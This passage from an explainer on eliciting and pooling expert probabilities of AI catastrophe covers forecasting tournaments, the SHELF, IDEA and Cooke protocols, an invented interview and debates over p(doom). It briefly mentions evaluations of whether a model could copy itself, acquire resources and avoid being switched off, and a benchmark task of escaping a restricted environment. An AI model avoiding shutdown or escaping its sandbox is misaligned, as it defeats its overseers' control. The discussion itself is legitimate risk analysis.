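Early results could hardly show directly which camp was right about extinction risk, because both expected humanity to survive the first few years. The AI experts put extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% and the superforecasters at 0.0001%, so survival until then will favor the superforecasters' view by a factor of only about 1.0002. Accuracy on short-run questions might still reveal who has better judgment, but many of these questions concerned improbable events or slow trends, where anyone who predicted little change did well. One commenter noted that several forecasters with outstanding records elsewhere, including the Samotsvety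 team, give higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was a small, hand-picked sample.

### Why the two camps disagree

FRI then brought together 22 people, some "concerned" and some "skeptical", to look more closely at the disagreement about AI. The concerned participants, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers they expected to change their minds the most.

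Poor discussion does not seem to explain the gap. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end participants largely understood each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly moved closer together. This makes it less likely that the comment threads and anonymous teammates were the main obstacle in 2022.

Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. Karger said that even the best crux would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. One of the strongest cruxes for the concerned group was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. That finding would alarm the skeptics too, raising their estimate tenfold, from about 0.1% to 1%.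 But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so the expected change in their estimate was less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and the question scored poorly as a crux for them.

Karger thinks the evidence points to different expectations about the longer run and more general differences in outlook. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological threats and nuclear weapons. A view about how fragile the world is might explain this pattern, which a view about AI alone wouldn't. For example, someone who expects governments to handle new dangers badly has a reason to raise all three estimates.

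The two camps agreed on some important questions. The skeptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI systems would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Karger points out that they may have pictured different systems. The concerned group also gave a 40% chance, and the skeptics 30%, of a broader set of AI disasters over the next thousand years, including human extinction and cases in which the population fell by at least half and well-being dropped sharply.

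If the danger were the same every year, a 30% risk over a thousand years would mean a risk of about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times the skeptics' answer of 0.12%. Some of the difference comes from the broader definition, but much of it is probably because the skeptics expect the danger later. A typical skeptic and a typical worried expert could give much the same answer if asked whether an AI disaster is "likely" with no date given.

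## A structured interview with a researcher who has said "likely"

When a researcher has written that AI catastrophe is "likely", an interview, unlike a survey, allows follow-up questions about what she meant. The interviewer can find out which event and date she had in mind before asking for a number, and can then check the number in several ways. Nuclear regulators, conservation scientists and others who need probabilities for poorly understood dangers use standard procedures called elicitation protocols. Three well-established protocols are the Sheffield framework (SHELF), the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model. They are mainly for groups of experts, but many of their steps also work with one person.

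### The Sheffield framework

The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. In a SHELF session, a facilitator gathers a few experts, reviews the evidence with them and asks each to make a private judgment before the group discusses it. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) describes three ways to make that judgment. Suppose the question is when someone will first build human-level AI. In the quartile method, an expert names a year that the event is equally likely to fall before or after, then splits each half into two equally likely parts. If she names 2060, then 2042 and 2090, she gives a 25% chance to each of the four periods, the last of which includes "never". The tertile method uses three equally likely periods. In the roulette method, she places chips on a grid of decades. If she has 20 chips, each stands for a 5%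 chance.

Working alone first protects experts from anchoring, which means staying too close to a number they have just heard from another expert. It also leaves a record of what each person thought before anyone senior spoke.

The facilitator then shows the group all the answers, and the experts explain their differences. To reach a joint answer, they consider what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the discussion. An expert who still prefers her own dates can accept that such an observer would give her colleagues' answers some weight, without pretending that they persuaded her. But the group still has to reach what Gosling (2018), in *SHELF*, calls a consensus, and a confident speaker can pull it towards his own view.

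According to the SHELF website, the method needs only trivial changes for a single expert. SHELF's software also lets a facilitator handle a hard question by asking how a related matter will turn out and what would follow from each outcome. For catastrophe, an interviewer can ask how human-level AI will turn out, then how likely catastrophe would be under each outcome.

### The IDEA protocol

*Who to Trust?* (Methods Blog, 2018) explains that conservation projects can rarely afford to bring experts together or hire a trained facilitator. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) also works remotely. Hemming's *The IDEA Protocol and performance weighting for expert elicitation* sets out the steps. A coordinator recruits a diverse group, and each member investigates the problem alone and submits a private estimate. The coordinator shows the members how their answers compare,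 and a facilitator leads a discussion. Each member then makes a second, anonymous estimate, and the coordinator combines the second estimates mathematically.

The members don't have to agree. They use the discussion to share evidence and clarify ambiguous wording, and each can then privately disregard a persuasive colleague's view. This should protect them from group pressure better than seeking consensus would.

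For each quantity, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and her confidence that the truth lies within her range. Considering the extremes first makes her think of reasons why the answer might be low or high before she settles on a number, which works against anchoring and overconfidence. She chooses her own level of confidence because people asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow. The coordinator can later widen her range to 90% by stretching the distance from the best guess to each end in proportion. For example, if her range is 40 to 80, her best guess is 60 and she is 50% confident, the distance grows from 20 to 20 × 90/50 = 36, which gives a 90% range of 24 to 96.

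In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people estimated 14 future events on the Great Barrier Reef. The researchers randomly divided them into eight groups and compared their answers with what happened. The study presents the protocol as a practical way to improve judgments made remotely. But unlike the reef, which has a long record of measurements, AI catastrophe has none.

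### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) recommends about ten questions from the experts' own field whose answers the analyst knows or will learn. For each, an expert typically gives a median and a 90% range. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her ranges, 45% between the bottom and the median, 45% between the median and the top, and 5% above.

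Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) describe this as treating each expert as a statistical hypothesis. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For N questions, the analyst calculates

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ),

where sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i and pᵢ is the expected share, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

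Suppose Ana's four intervals contain one, four, five and zero of the ten true values. Her calibration score is about 0.68. Ben's ranges are too narrow, and his intervals contain three, two, two and three. His score is about 0.002, more than 300 times lower.

The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones. Even if Ben's information score is three times Ana's, she still gets over 100 times his weight. Analysts can also exclude everyone below a chosen calibration score. Letting experts choose their own weights would be easier, but *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* (2021) points out that overconfident people may then get too much weight, and that women have tended to rate their expertise lower than men have.

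Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation* (2018) examined 33 applications of the classical model between 2006 and 2015. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which is a good reason for testing them. Colson and Cooke's *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* reports that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 applications. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes another comparison, in which performance weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases but were the best of three methods in only 27.

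These totals come from using the same test questions to choose the weights and to judge them, which favors performance weights, so a fairer test uses new questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts who answered 20 test questions and then 40 new ones. Performance weights reduced the error on the new questions by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The improvement mostly disappeared when the analyst also chose which experts to exclude based on what worked best on the test questions. Because the experts were simulated, these figures don't measure how much real panels gain.

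The paper was mainly about test questions that depend on each other. An expert who misjudges one trend can get many such questions wrong at once, as with the AI questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. The usual score counts each miss as separate evidence against her. In the simulations, this dependence made the weights only slightly worse, as long as the poorly calibrated experts were clearly worse than the others.

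### Trials on AI risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) used IDEA with seven cybersecurity experts. They told the experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware against a large company without AI. The experts estimated how much a language model would raise this chance, given the hardest test task the model could solve, and discussed their answers in two separate groups.

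One task, which took the fastest human team about four hours, involved escaping from a restricted programming environment. Five experts gave estimates for it.

| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

Estimates converged within each group, but the two groups moved apart, and the gap between their closest members grew from 5 percentage points to 22. Group A thought many criminals lacked technical skills and would benefit a lot from such a model. Group B thought tidy puzzles were weak evidence about the messy work of creating malware. Although the experts revised their estimates individually, either group alone would have looked like a fairly united panel.

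Discussion also seems to have corrected misunderstandings. On the easiest task, one expert's estimate fell from 75% to 30%. Murray and colleagues later discarded two people's answers because they had misread the question. Others asked how strong the company's defenses were, and whether the model could solve the task once or every time. The 25% starting figure may have anchored the estimates, since six of the seven initial ones for the easiest task were between 25% and 35%. Some participants felt inclined to raise their estimates with each new task because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

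Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, then applied IDEA to a complete ransomware attack. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part, and each had to make up to 50 estimates with ranges and reasons. An expert who knows that she disagrees with her colleagues has some reason to give a wider range. Across experts, the correlation between the width of their ranges and their distance from the group's average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were almost as sure when they disagreed with the group as when they agreed. They could still have been right, but asking for a range doesn't make everyone allow for disagreement.

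Such exercises can take each expert up to a month of part-time work for one risk model, according to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Murray and colleagues also had a language model simulate several experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) wanted to know whether models could replace human experts, partly because so few people understand both AI development and the area of harm. But an interviewer can't learn from a model what a particular researcher meant by "likely".

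The largest recent exercise used the Delphi method, on which IDEA is based. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over three anonymous rounds. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, the average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was 21.5% if nobody took additional precautions, and about 12% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective ones. But "catastrophe" included any harm that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The researchers raised the financial threshold from a planned $10 billion because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. An expert could give 21.5% on this definition and still think extinction almost impossible.

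### An invented interview

Marta, an invented researcher, has written in an essay that AI catastrophe is "likely". Her interviewer starts by establishing the event and the date, and avoids mentioning Ord's one in six or any other published figure that might anchor her estimate.

Marta says she means an existential catastrophe caused by AI, whether or not somebody intended it. Her essay gave no date, so she chooses the end of 2100. She and the interviewer define human-level AI as systems that can do almost all intellectual work as well as people can.

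The interviewer asks how probable it is that someone will build such systems by the end of 2100. Marta gives 60% as the lowest plausible figure, 95% as the highest and 80% as her best guess. Assuming that someone does, she puts the probability of catastrophe by the same date at 10% to 40%, with a best guess of 25%. Her best guesses imply

0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20, or 20%.

She considers an AI catastrophe without human-level AI too improbable to affect a rounded total. If she had given it a 5% chance, the total would have been 21%. Splitting a question can introduce errors, as Carlsmith's critics pointed out, so the interviewer treats 20% as provisional.

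Next, the interviewer asks what share of these catastrophes would be extinctions. Marta says 30%, which makes her probability of extinction 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. In the other cases, some people survive but humanity permanently loses most of its potential.

To check the 20%, the interviewer brings out a wheel with an adjustable red sector. Marta chooses between two imaginary prizes of equal value. She wins one if an AI catastrophe happens by the end of 2100, and the other if the wheel stops on red. She chooses the wheel when half of it is red, and the catastrophe prize when only 5% is. The interviewer narrows the range from both sides, trying 35% and then 10%, so that her answer doesn't depend on where the wheel started. She can't decide when the red sector is between 15% and 25% of the wheel.

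This fits her 20%. If she had firmly preferred the wheel when 20% of it was red, her credence in catastrophe would have been lower than her earlier answers implied, and she would have had to reconsider the 80% or the 25%. Her choice when the wheel was half red also shows that "likely" in her essay did not mean more probable than not.

The prizes have to be imaginary because, as with payments for accurate forecasts, nobody could collect one after extinction. Betting on survival instead wouldn't help. If the wheel also paid out in 2101, both prizes would be worth something only if humanity survived, and then the bet on survival would always pay but the wheel might not, so she would choose the bet on survival whatever her credence. The interviewer asks her to imagine that the money goes to somebody the catastrophe wouldn't affect, or simply to say which outcome she is more confident of.

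A wheel also becomes useless for very small probabilities. A 20% sector spans 72 degrees and a 6% sector about 22, but a 0.1% sector spans only about a third of a degree. For a probability that small, the interviewer could ask whether the catastrophe is more probable than ten heads in a row from tosses of a fair coin, which has a chance of about one in 1,000.

Then the interviewer asks Marta what she would say if she ignored everyone else's opinion. She says 35%. She had come down to 20% because several colleagues she respects are much less worried. The interviewer records 35% as her independent impression and 20% as her all-things-considered credence. He also asks whether she would have given the same answers six months ago. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may overestimate a risk after a recent, well-publicized failure.

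Finally, the interviewer reads the result back in words. Marta thinks there is about a one in five chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2100, and about a one in 17 chance that it will cause human extinction. She thinks it is four times as probable that AI will cause no existential catastrophe by then. Marta hesitates, because her essay sounded gloomier, but she keeps the number. She explains that she wrote "likely" because a one in five chance is more than enough to justify preparing, and she decides to replace the word with "about a 20% chance".

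### Combining three answers

Suppose the interviewer asks three other researchers the same questions, and they put the probability of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2100 at 1%, 10% and 50%. The interviewer can pool their answers in several ways.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (1% + 10% + 50%) / 3 | 20.3% |
| Median | the middle answer | 10% |
| Geometric mean of odds | cube root of 1/99 × 1/9 × 1, which is odds of 0.104 | 9.4% |

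The arithmetic mean is defensible if one of the researchers is right and there is no way to tell which. If three engineers give these figures for a dam and only one has looked inside it, 20.3% is the figure to act on for someone who doesn't know which engineer that was. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a similar case in which two experts say 10% and 1%. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%. Murray and colleagues combined their ransomware estimates by choosing one expert at random for each run of their simulation, which is much like taking an arithmetic mean.

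The geometric mean of odds makes more sense if each researcher has part of the truth. It also handles new evidence more consistently. Suppose all three learn something that doubles their odds. The geometric mean of their odds also doubles, so the pooled probability rises to 17.2% whether the update comes before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean rises to 28.9% if the researchers update first, but to 33.8% if someone pools their original answers and then updates.

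But one very low answer can dominate a geometric mean, as the smallest forecasts did in the tournament. If the most skeptical researcher said one in a million instead of 1%, the pooled figure would fall from 9.4% to about 0.5%. So the rule is hard to defend unless the interviewer has checked that the researcher really means such a small number.

The median is safest when some answers may be mistakes, but it ignores how worried or unworried the other respondents are. With only three respondents, it is one person's opinion.

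None of these rules is right if the researchers started from the same probability and then found separate evidence. Suppose they all started at 10%. The researcher now at 1% has evidence that divided the odds by 11, the one still at 10% has found nothing useful, and the one at 50% has evidence that multiplied the odds by nine. Combining their evidence changes the odds from 1/9 to 1/11, a probability of 8.3%. For the same reason, the interviewer should combine independent impressions rather than all-things-considered credences.

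The choice of rule doesn't always matter. A precaution worth taking at any probability above 8% is justified under all three rules in the table, while one that requires a probability of 15% is justified only under the arithmetic mean. Before pooling the estimates, the interviewer should check that all three researchers meant the same event.

### Without similar test questions

To give these researchers different weights, Cooke's model would need test questions that resemble an AI catastrophe. An interviewer could ask about next year's chip production or test scores, but a good record on those wouldn't show that a researcher can judge whether humanity will keep control of AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, forecasters' accuracy was almost unrelated to their estimates of long-run risk, so weighting them by accuracy would probably have changed the overall estimate very little.

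Overconfidence is therefore hard to detect. Marta's ranges for chip production might be about right while her 10% to 40% for catastrophe is far too narrow, and no test would show this. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about risks without historical base rates, including misaligned AI and dangerous capabilities, than about risks with precedents, such as cybercrime. They also acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such studies may be more worried than those who don't.

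Anchoring and group pressure also start long before the interview. Keeping Ord's figure out of the conversation doesn't help much if Marta has known it for years. Her 35% is her guess at what she would think without her colleagues, many of whom supplied the arguments she is relying on. A second interviewer could repeat the wheel with a different starting point, or ask her to imagine that it is 2101 and no catastrophe has happened, and to explain why. These checks might expose an unstable answer, but a researcher can be consistent and still be wrong. If the researchers at 1%, 10% and 50% all pass, the interviewer has no test score for choosing between them and has to weight them equally by default.

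## Researchers who decline to give a number

Marta gave a number at the end of her interview because she was willing to work one out. Other people who know the subject well refuse to give one, including some who think AI could kill everyone.

A researcher who declines to give a number may not have one, may not trust the one she has, or may trust it but keep it private because of what others would do with it. An interviewer can help someone who has no number by offering comparisons, such as a probability wheel. Comparisons won't help a researcher who knows her credence but fears a headline, though a promise of anonymity might.

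### What they said

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI will kill everyone by default, yet he has advised against most made-up probabilities since at least 2008. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, Yudkowsky (2008) compares the problem to catching a ball, which a fielder does better by instinct than by calculating a probability for every spot where the ball might land. He thinks a vague feeling of uncertainty may likewise work better if nobody translates it into a percentage. "Numbers should come from numbers," he wrote, so he usually writes "probably" instead of "70%".

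Yudkowsky's main example is the Large Hadron Collider. A speaker at a conference on global catastrophes gave at least a one in 1,000 chance that the papers arguing that the collider was safe were wrong, and at least a one in 1,000 chance that it would destroy the world if they were. Together these imply a risk of at least one in a million. Yudkowsky accepted that the papers might contain a mistake, but thought the numbers gave "very shaky reasoning an undue air of authority". They also made it seem that another paper could settle the matter, when anyone could make the same objection to that paper.

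He admitted that his own judgments conflicted. A lottery machine with exactly a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider did. But he didn't believe he could make a million statements as secure as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only once. He refused to change either judgment just to make them agree, because that might not make him more accurate. This is reasonable, but he could only notice the conflict by trying out numbers. He granted that numbers are useful for this, so he was mainly arguing against trusting them.

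The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces a later thread in which Yudkowsky makes five objections to p(doom). He argues that the probability should depend on what people do about the danger, and that people with the same number may have very different models of the world. He says his own intuitions are only rough log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), and he doesn't force his mind to express them that way. He also thinks that most people lack the calibration training to give a meaningful number, and that the number has become a social marker, "some sort of weird astrological sign". He would rather ask people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that would prevent extinction.

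The same post quotes Neel Nanda, who works on the internals of AI models. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he declined because he was "not particularly confident" in his answer. He also thought that routinely asking people for quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are.

So Nanda apparently had an answer. He had published one in 2021, when he reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the chance of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 9%. That question had a deadline and six defined steps, and he had time to think about it. His refusal therefore seems to apply only to casual estimates.

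Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objects to forming a number at all. On the podcast Hard Fork, he called it "nonsense" to put a probability on the risk. He noted that two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, disagree about it, and said he knew only that the risk was "non-zero". His colleague Lila Ibrahim gave a similar answer in 2026, calling estimates "just guessing" but saying the risk was "not zero" (Basir 2026, *Can AI cause human extinction?*).

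"Non-zero" covers everything from one in a billion to near certainty. Disagreement between experts is a good reason to avoid extreme probabilities, but it doesn't prevent anyone from having a credence. Hassabis has also given warnings in words, saying in May 2026 that humanity had "little margin for error" over the next decade (The Stanford Daily, *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at "species-level transition"*, 2026).

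Some decisions don't require a number for the total risk. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be. He notes that if mathematicians reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million lives in expectation. If he means percentage points, this is true whether the risk falls from 2% to 1.9% or from 50% to 49.9%. But someone still has to estimate the reduction, which may be harder than estimating the total.

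### Which doom, and under which policy?

A researcher may refuse to answer because she doesn't know what the question means. *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists several possible meanings, including AI killing everyone within five to ten years and humanity dying soon after superintelligence arrives, assuming that it does. A commenter on the post imagines Alice and Bob, who both think humanity will very probably lose power to AI but survive. Alice says 90% because she counts this as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only extinction. Alice wrongly concludes that Bob expects humanity to stay in control.

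The ambiguity of "doom" is a good reason to refuse to give a "p(doom)", but it doesn't apply to a question about whether AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2100. Using words instead of a number doesn't help, because "doom is likely" is just as ambiguous.

Yudkowsky's point about policy applies even when the event is clearly defined. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 60% if companies race each other and 5% if governments agree to a treaty, and gives the treaty a 25% chance. Her overall credence is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 5%, or about 46%. A government deciding whether to negotiate needs the 60% and the 5%, and it can't recover them from the 46%. If she comes to think the treaty is more likely, her overall figure will fall even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

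She can answer this objection by publishing the two conditional probabilities, but she has to describe the conditions carefully. A commenter on an essay about policy and AI risk points out that asteroid risk has a natural baseline, which is what happens if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. AI has no such baseline, because companies already try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them. The post about Yudkowsky's thread suggests asking about superintelligence built soon with present techniques. Someone objected in reply that developers will be using other techniques by then, and that listeners will mistake the answer for a forecast.

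Yudkowsky's alternative question has similar problems. Commenters asked who would carry out the "minimum" policy, why it had to be a single policy, and how small the remaining risk must be for a policy to count as preventing extinction. One commenter recalled him saying that he would take any solution that left the risk at 50% or less. Someone who insisted on 1% would name a much stricter policy, even if they agreed with him about AI. The questioner would therefore still need to ask for a probability to interpret the answers.

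### What a number leaves out

Two of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a total of 2% for almost opposite reasons, so Yudkowsky is right that equal numbers can hide different models. A commenter on his thread compares this to two people who each have a list of numbers and tell each other only the average. If both say "seven", they will probably assume they agree, although their lists may have nothing in common.

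Two people can give the same number, or both say "likely", and still disagree, so numbers are more useful for finding disagreements than for confirming agreement. *In partial defence of p(doom)* describes using them this way in conversations with people who work at leading AI companies. If someone says less than 1%, the writer assumes they probably don't know the arguments, and may explain them. If someone says 80%, he talks about what a person in their position should do.

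People may also discuss the number instead of the argument. One forum writer leaves figures out of his posts because otherwise about half the comments would be about the figure. The economist Tim Harford is suspicious of where the number comes from. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he jokes that people who find the considerations too complicated to hold in their heads can "just make up a number".

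Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten that a probability is the result of reasoning, not a substitute for it. He compares saying that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio puts the risk at 20% with saying that climatologists believe in global warming. From either sentence, a listener learns that someone knowledgeable has reasons worth looking up, though not what the evidence is. The comparison is weaker than it looks because AI researchers lack the broad agreement that climatologists have. A listener can find another expert whose number supports the opposite conclusion, and then has to read the arguments anyway.

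Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, so the complaint about calibration applies to everyone, including people who call the risk negligible. An uncalibrated estimate can still be informative if its error has some limit. Suppose Ana's odds of 1 to 9 could be wrong by up to a factor of ten either way. The true odds would then be between 1 to 90 and 10 to 9, which is a probability between about 1% and 53%. This wide range still excludes both one in a million and 95%.

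*In partial defence* gives a personal estimate of about 80% and describes its author as "widely uncalibrated on such things", so readers can discount the figure accordingly. A researcher who cannot say whether the probability is 80% or one in a million has a better reason to decline to give a number than one who is only poorly calibrated.

### Badges, borrowed opinions and pressure

In *p(doom)*, Gary Marcus recalls a Bay Area workshop where participants had to introduce themselves with their name and their p(doom). People who have to answer in front of strangers may choose a number they think the group will approve of. *Stop talking about p(doom)* complains that a high number has become a way to show that one belongs, while opponents use "doomer" to dismiss everyone who is worried. A commenter replied that the belief itself signals belonging much more strongly than the number does. If so,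 dropping the number won't help much, but asking for it privately, before any discussion, should reduce the pressure to conform.

A published number can also change other people's numbers. Suppose a famous researcher publishes 30%, and nine colleagues who had each arrived at 6% move halfway towards her, to 18%. The average of the ten rises from 8.4% to 19.2%. Anyone who now surveys them and averages the answers will give her opinion 55% of the weight, instead of the 10% it would have had if all ten had answered independently.

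The colleagues could avoid this by reporting their independent impressions separately. Without numbers, they might still copy one another's level of worry. *In partial defence* concedes that p(doom) encourages this copying, but says it would happen without explicit probabilities too.

When people refuse to give a number, others may supply one for them. Marcus wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it at near 100%". Yudkowsky says that in his pessimistic post *Death with Dignity* he wrote about changing the log-odds and never tried to give an absolute number.

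Pressure from employers and the press gives researchers another reason not to give a number. Yudkowsky, Nanda and Hassabis didn't mention such pressure in these statements, although people under it might not say so. If Hassabis gave a high number, people would ask why his company builds the technology, and if he gave a low one, opponents of regulation would quote it. Even a careful figure can be misreported. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said "more than 10%" within the next decade, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gave the deadline as 2030.

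Researchers can form an estimate even if they have these reasons to keep it private. A researcher could say that she has an estimate but prefers not to publish it. Otherwise people may conclude that she has never thought about the question, or that she thinks the risk is too small to mention.

### Are the estimates too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) object to governments relying on forecasts of extinction from AI, though not to academics or companies making them. In their view, a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping companies from releasing AI models openly, owes them a justification that reasonable people could accept. They argue that a forecaster has only three ways to provide one, and that none works for extinction from AI.

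One way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events, as car insurers do. But animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are very weak evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Another way is to use a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. AI risk depends on technical progress and on governments, and nobody has a comparable model of these.

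The remaining way is to trust forecasters with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why this fails for rare events. One forecaster always gives the true probability. Another does the same, except that she never goes below 1%. They answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Her mistake affects only one question in a hundred and barely worsens her score on those, so luck on the other questions hides it.

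If her minimum is ε, the number of questions needed to tell the two forecasters apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score. With a minimum of 1%, that is about a hundred million and a trillion questions, respectively.

If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions would give the better forecaster a 95% chance of the better score under either rule. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. A long record on rare events could therefore show that someone always exaggerates their probability. But the questions would have to be about things like floods and coups, so the record wouldn't show whether she exaggerates the probability of extinction from AI.

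Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that policymakers can make good use of the numbers. Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before using that label. In their view, experts turn vague fears into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. They say governments should instead choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates and help even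 if the risk is negligible. They think restricting AI development fails this test and would probably increase existential risk.

Aryeh Englander, a doctoral student then working on estimates of this kind, replied in the comments that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can know that restrictions would probably raise it. He also thought that a good policy should help whether the risk turns out to be high or negligible.

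Marcus similarly argues that being unable to estimate a danger doesn't make anyone safer from it. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophe from synthetic biology either, but he still wants governments to take precautions.

The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. The burden that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is a political principle, and it is more convincing as an objection to a ban than to spending money on safety research, which restricts nobody's freedom to build AI. A government that decides against a ban has also made a judgment about the risk. It may not need a percentage, but it does need to think that the expected harm is too small to justify a ban.

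Unreliable estimates can be good enough for some decisions, depending on how wrong they could be before the decision changes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the median probabilities for extinction from AI by 2100 were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1% is justified by either figure, but one that needs a 1% risk is justified only by the experts' figure. If both estimates could be a hundred times too high, as Narayanan and Kapoor might say, neither precaution is clearly justified.

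### A credence of 1% to 30%

Some researchers decline because no single number seems right to them. Suppose that Ines, an invented researcher, thinks the evidence doesn't support a probability of catastrophe below 1% or above 30%, but sees no reason to prefer one value between those limits to another. Her credence is imprecise, which means it is a range instead of a single number. She assigns no weights to the values in that range, not even equal ones, so the midpoint of 15.5% would not represent her view.

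This range settles a decision only if all of it lies on one side of the break-even credence, the probability of catastrophe at which a precaution's expected benefit equals its cost. For the $250 billion precaution in the discussion of Toby Ord's estimate, the break-even credence was 50% if only the ten billion people living this century were at stake. That is above Ines's whole range, so she should reject the precaution. With a billion-year future at stake, it was one in two million, which is below her whole range, so she should accept it. In the middle case it was about 8%, which falls within her range, so the range doesn't settle the decision.

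Ines then needs a further rule, and her evidence doesn't determine which one. Under a cautious rule, she judges each option by its worst expected result across the range. Here that means acting as if the probability were 30%, so she buys the precaution. Under a more permissive rule, she excludes an option only if another does better at every probability in the range, so she may buy the precaution or not.

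Because of cases like this, Englander recommends finding the thresholds before refining the estimate. In a comment on Marcus's essay, he describes someone who would make the same choices at any p(doom) between 10% and 90%. If all the plausible estimates fall in that range, more analysis won't change those choices. Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, gives the same range for Miles's own p(doom) and adds that it depends heavily on how humanity responds. Even so wide a range justifies any precaution that would be worthwhile at 10%.

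People also use ranges to predict where they would end up after more thought. Someone who means "1% to 30%" this way has some idea of how probable the different values are, so she does have a single credence, which is their weighted average. Suppose she spreads her weight evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that 2% to 4% gets as much as 10% to 20%. Half of the weight is then below about 5.5%, but the average is about 8.5%.

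Narayanan and Kapoor point out that proper scoring rules reward reporting the average, although a forecaster might feel that the median is closer to what she believes. With a break-even credence of 8%, the precaution is worth taking if she uses the average but not if she uses the median. She should use the average if the aim is to save the most lives in expectation.

An interviewer can find out which kind of range a person has. Suppose Ines can't choose between a bet that pays a prize if catastrophe happens and one that pays the same prize if a wheel with a 10% red sector stops on red. The interviewer then adds $10 to the prize for the wheel. If her credence is exactly 10%, she will now choose the wheel, but if it is imprecise, she will probably still be unable to choose.

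New evidence doesn't necessarily narrow an imprecise credence. If Ines's range is 1% to 30% and she learns something that triples the odds of catastrophe, her range becomes about 3% to 56%, so she can be much more worried and still have no single number to give.

### Saying how much the number might move

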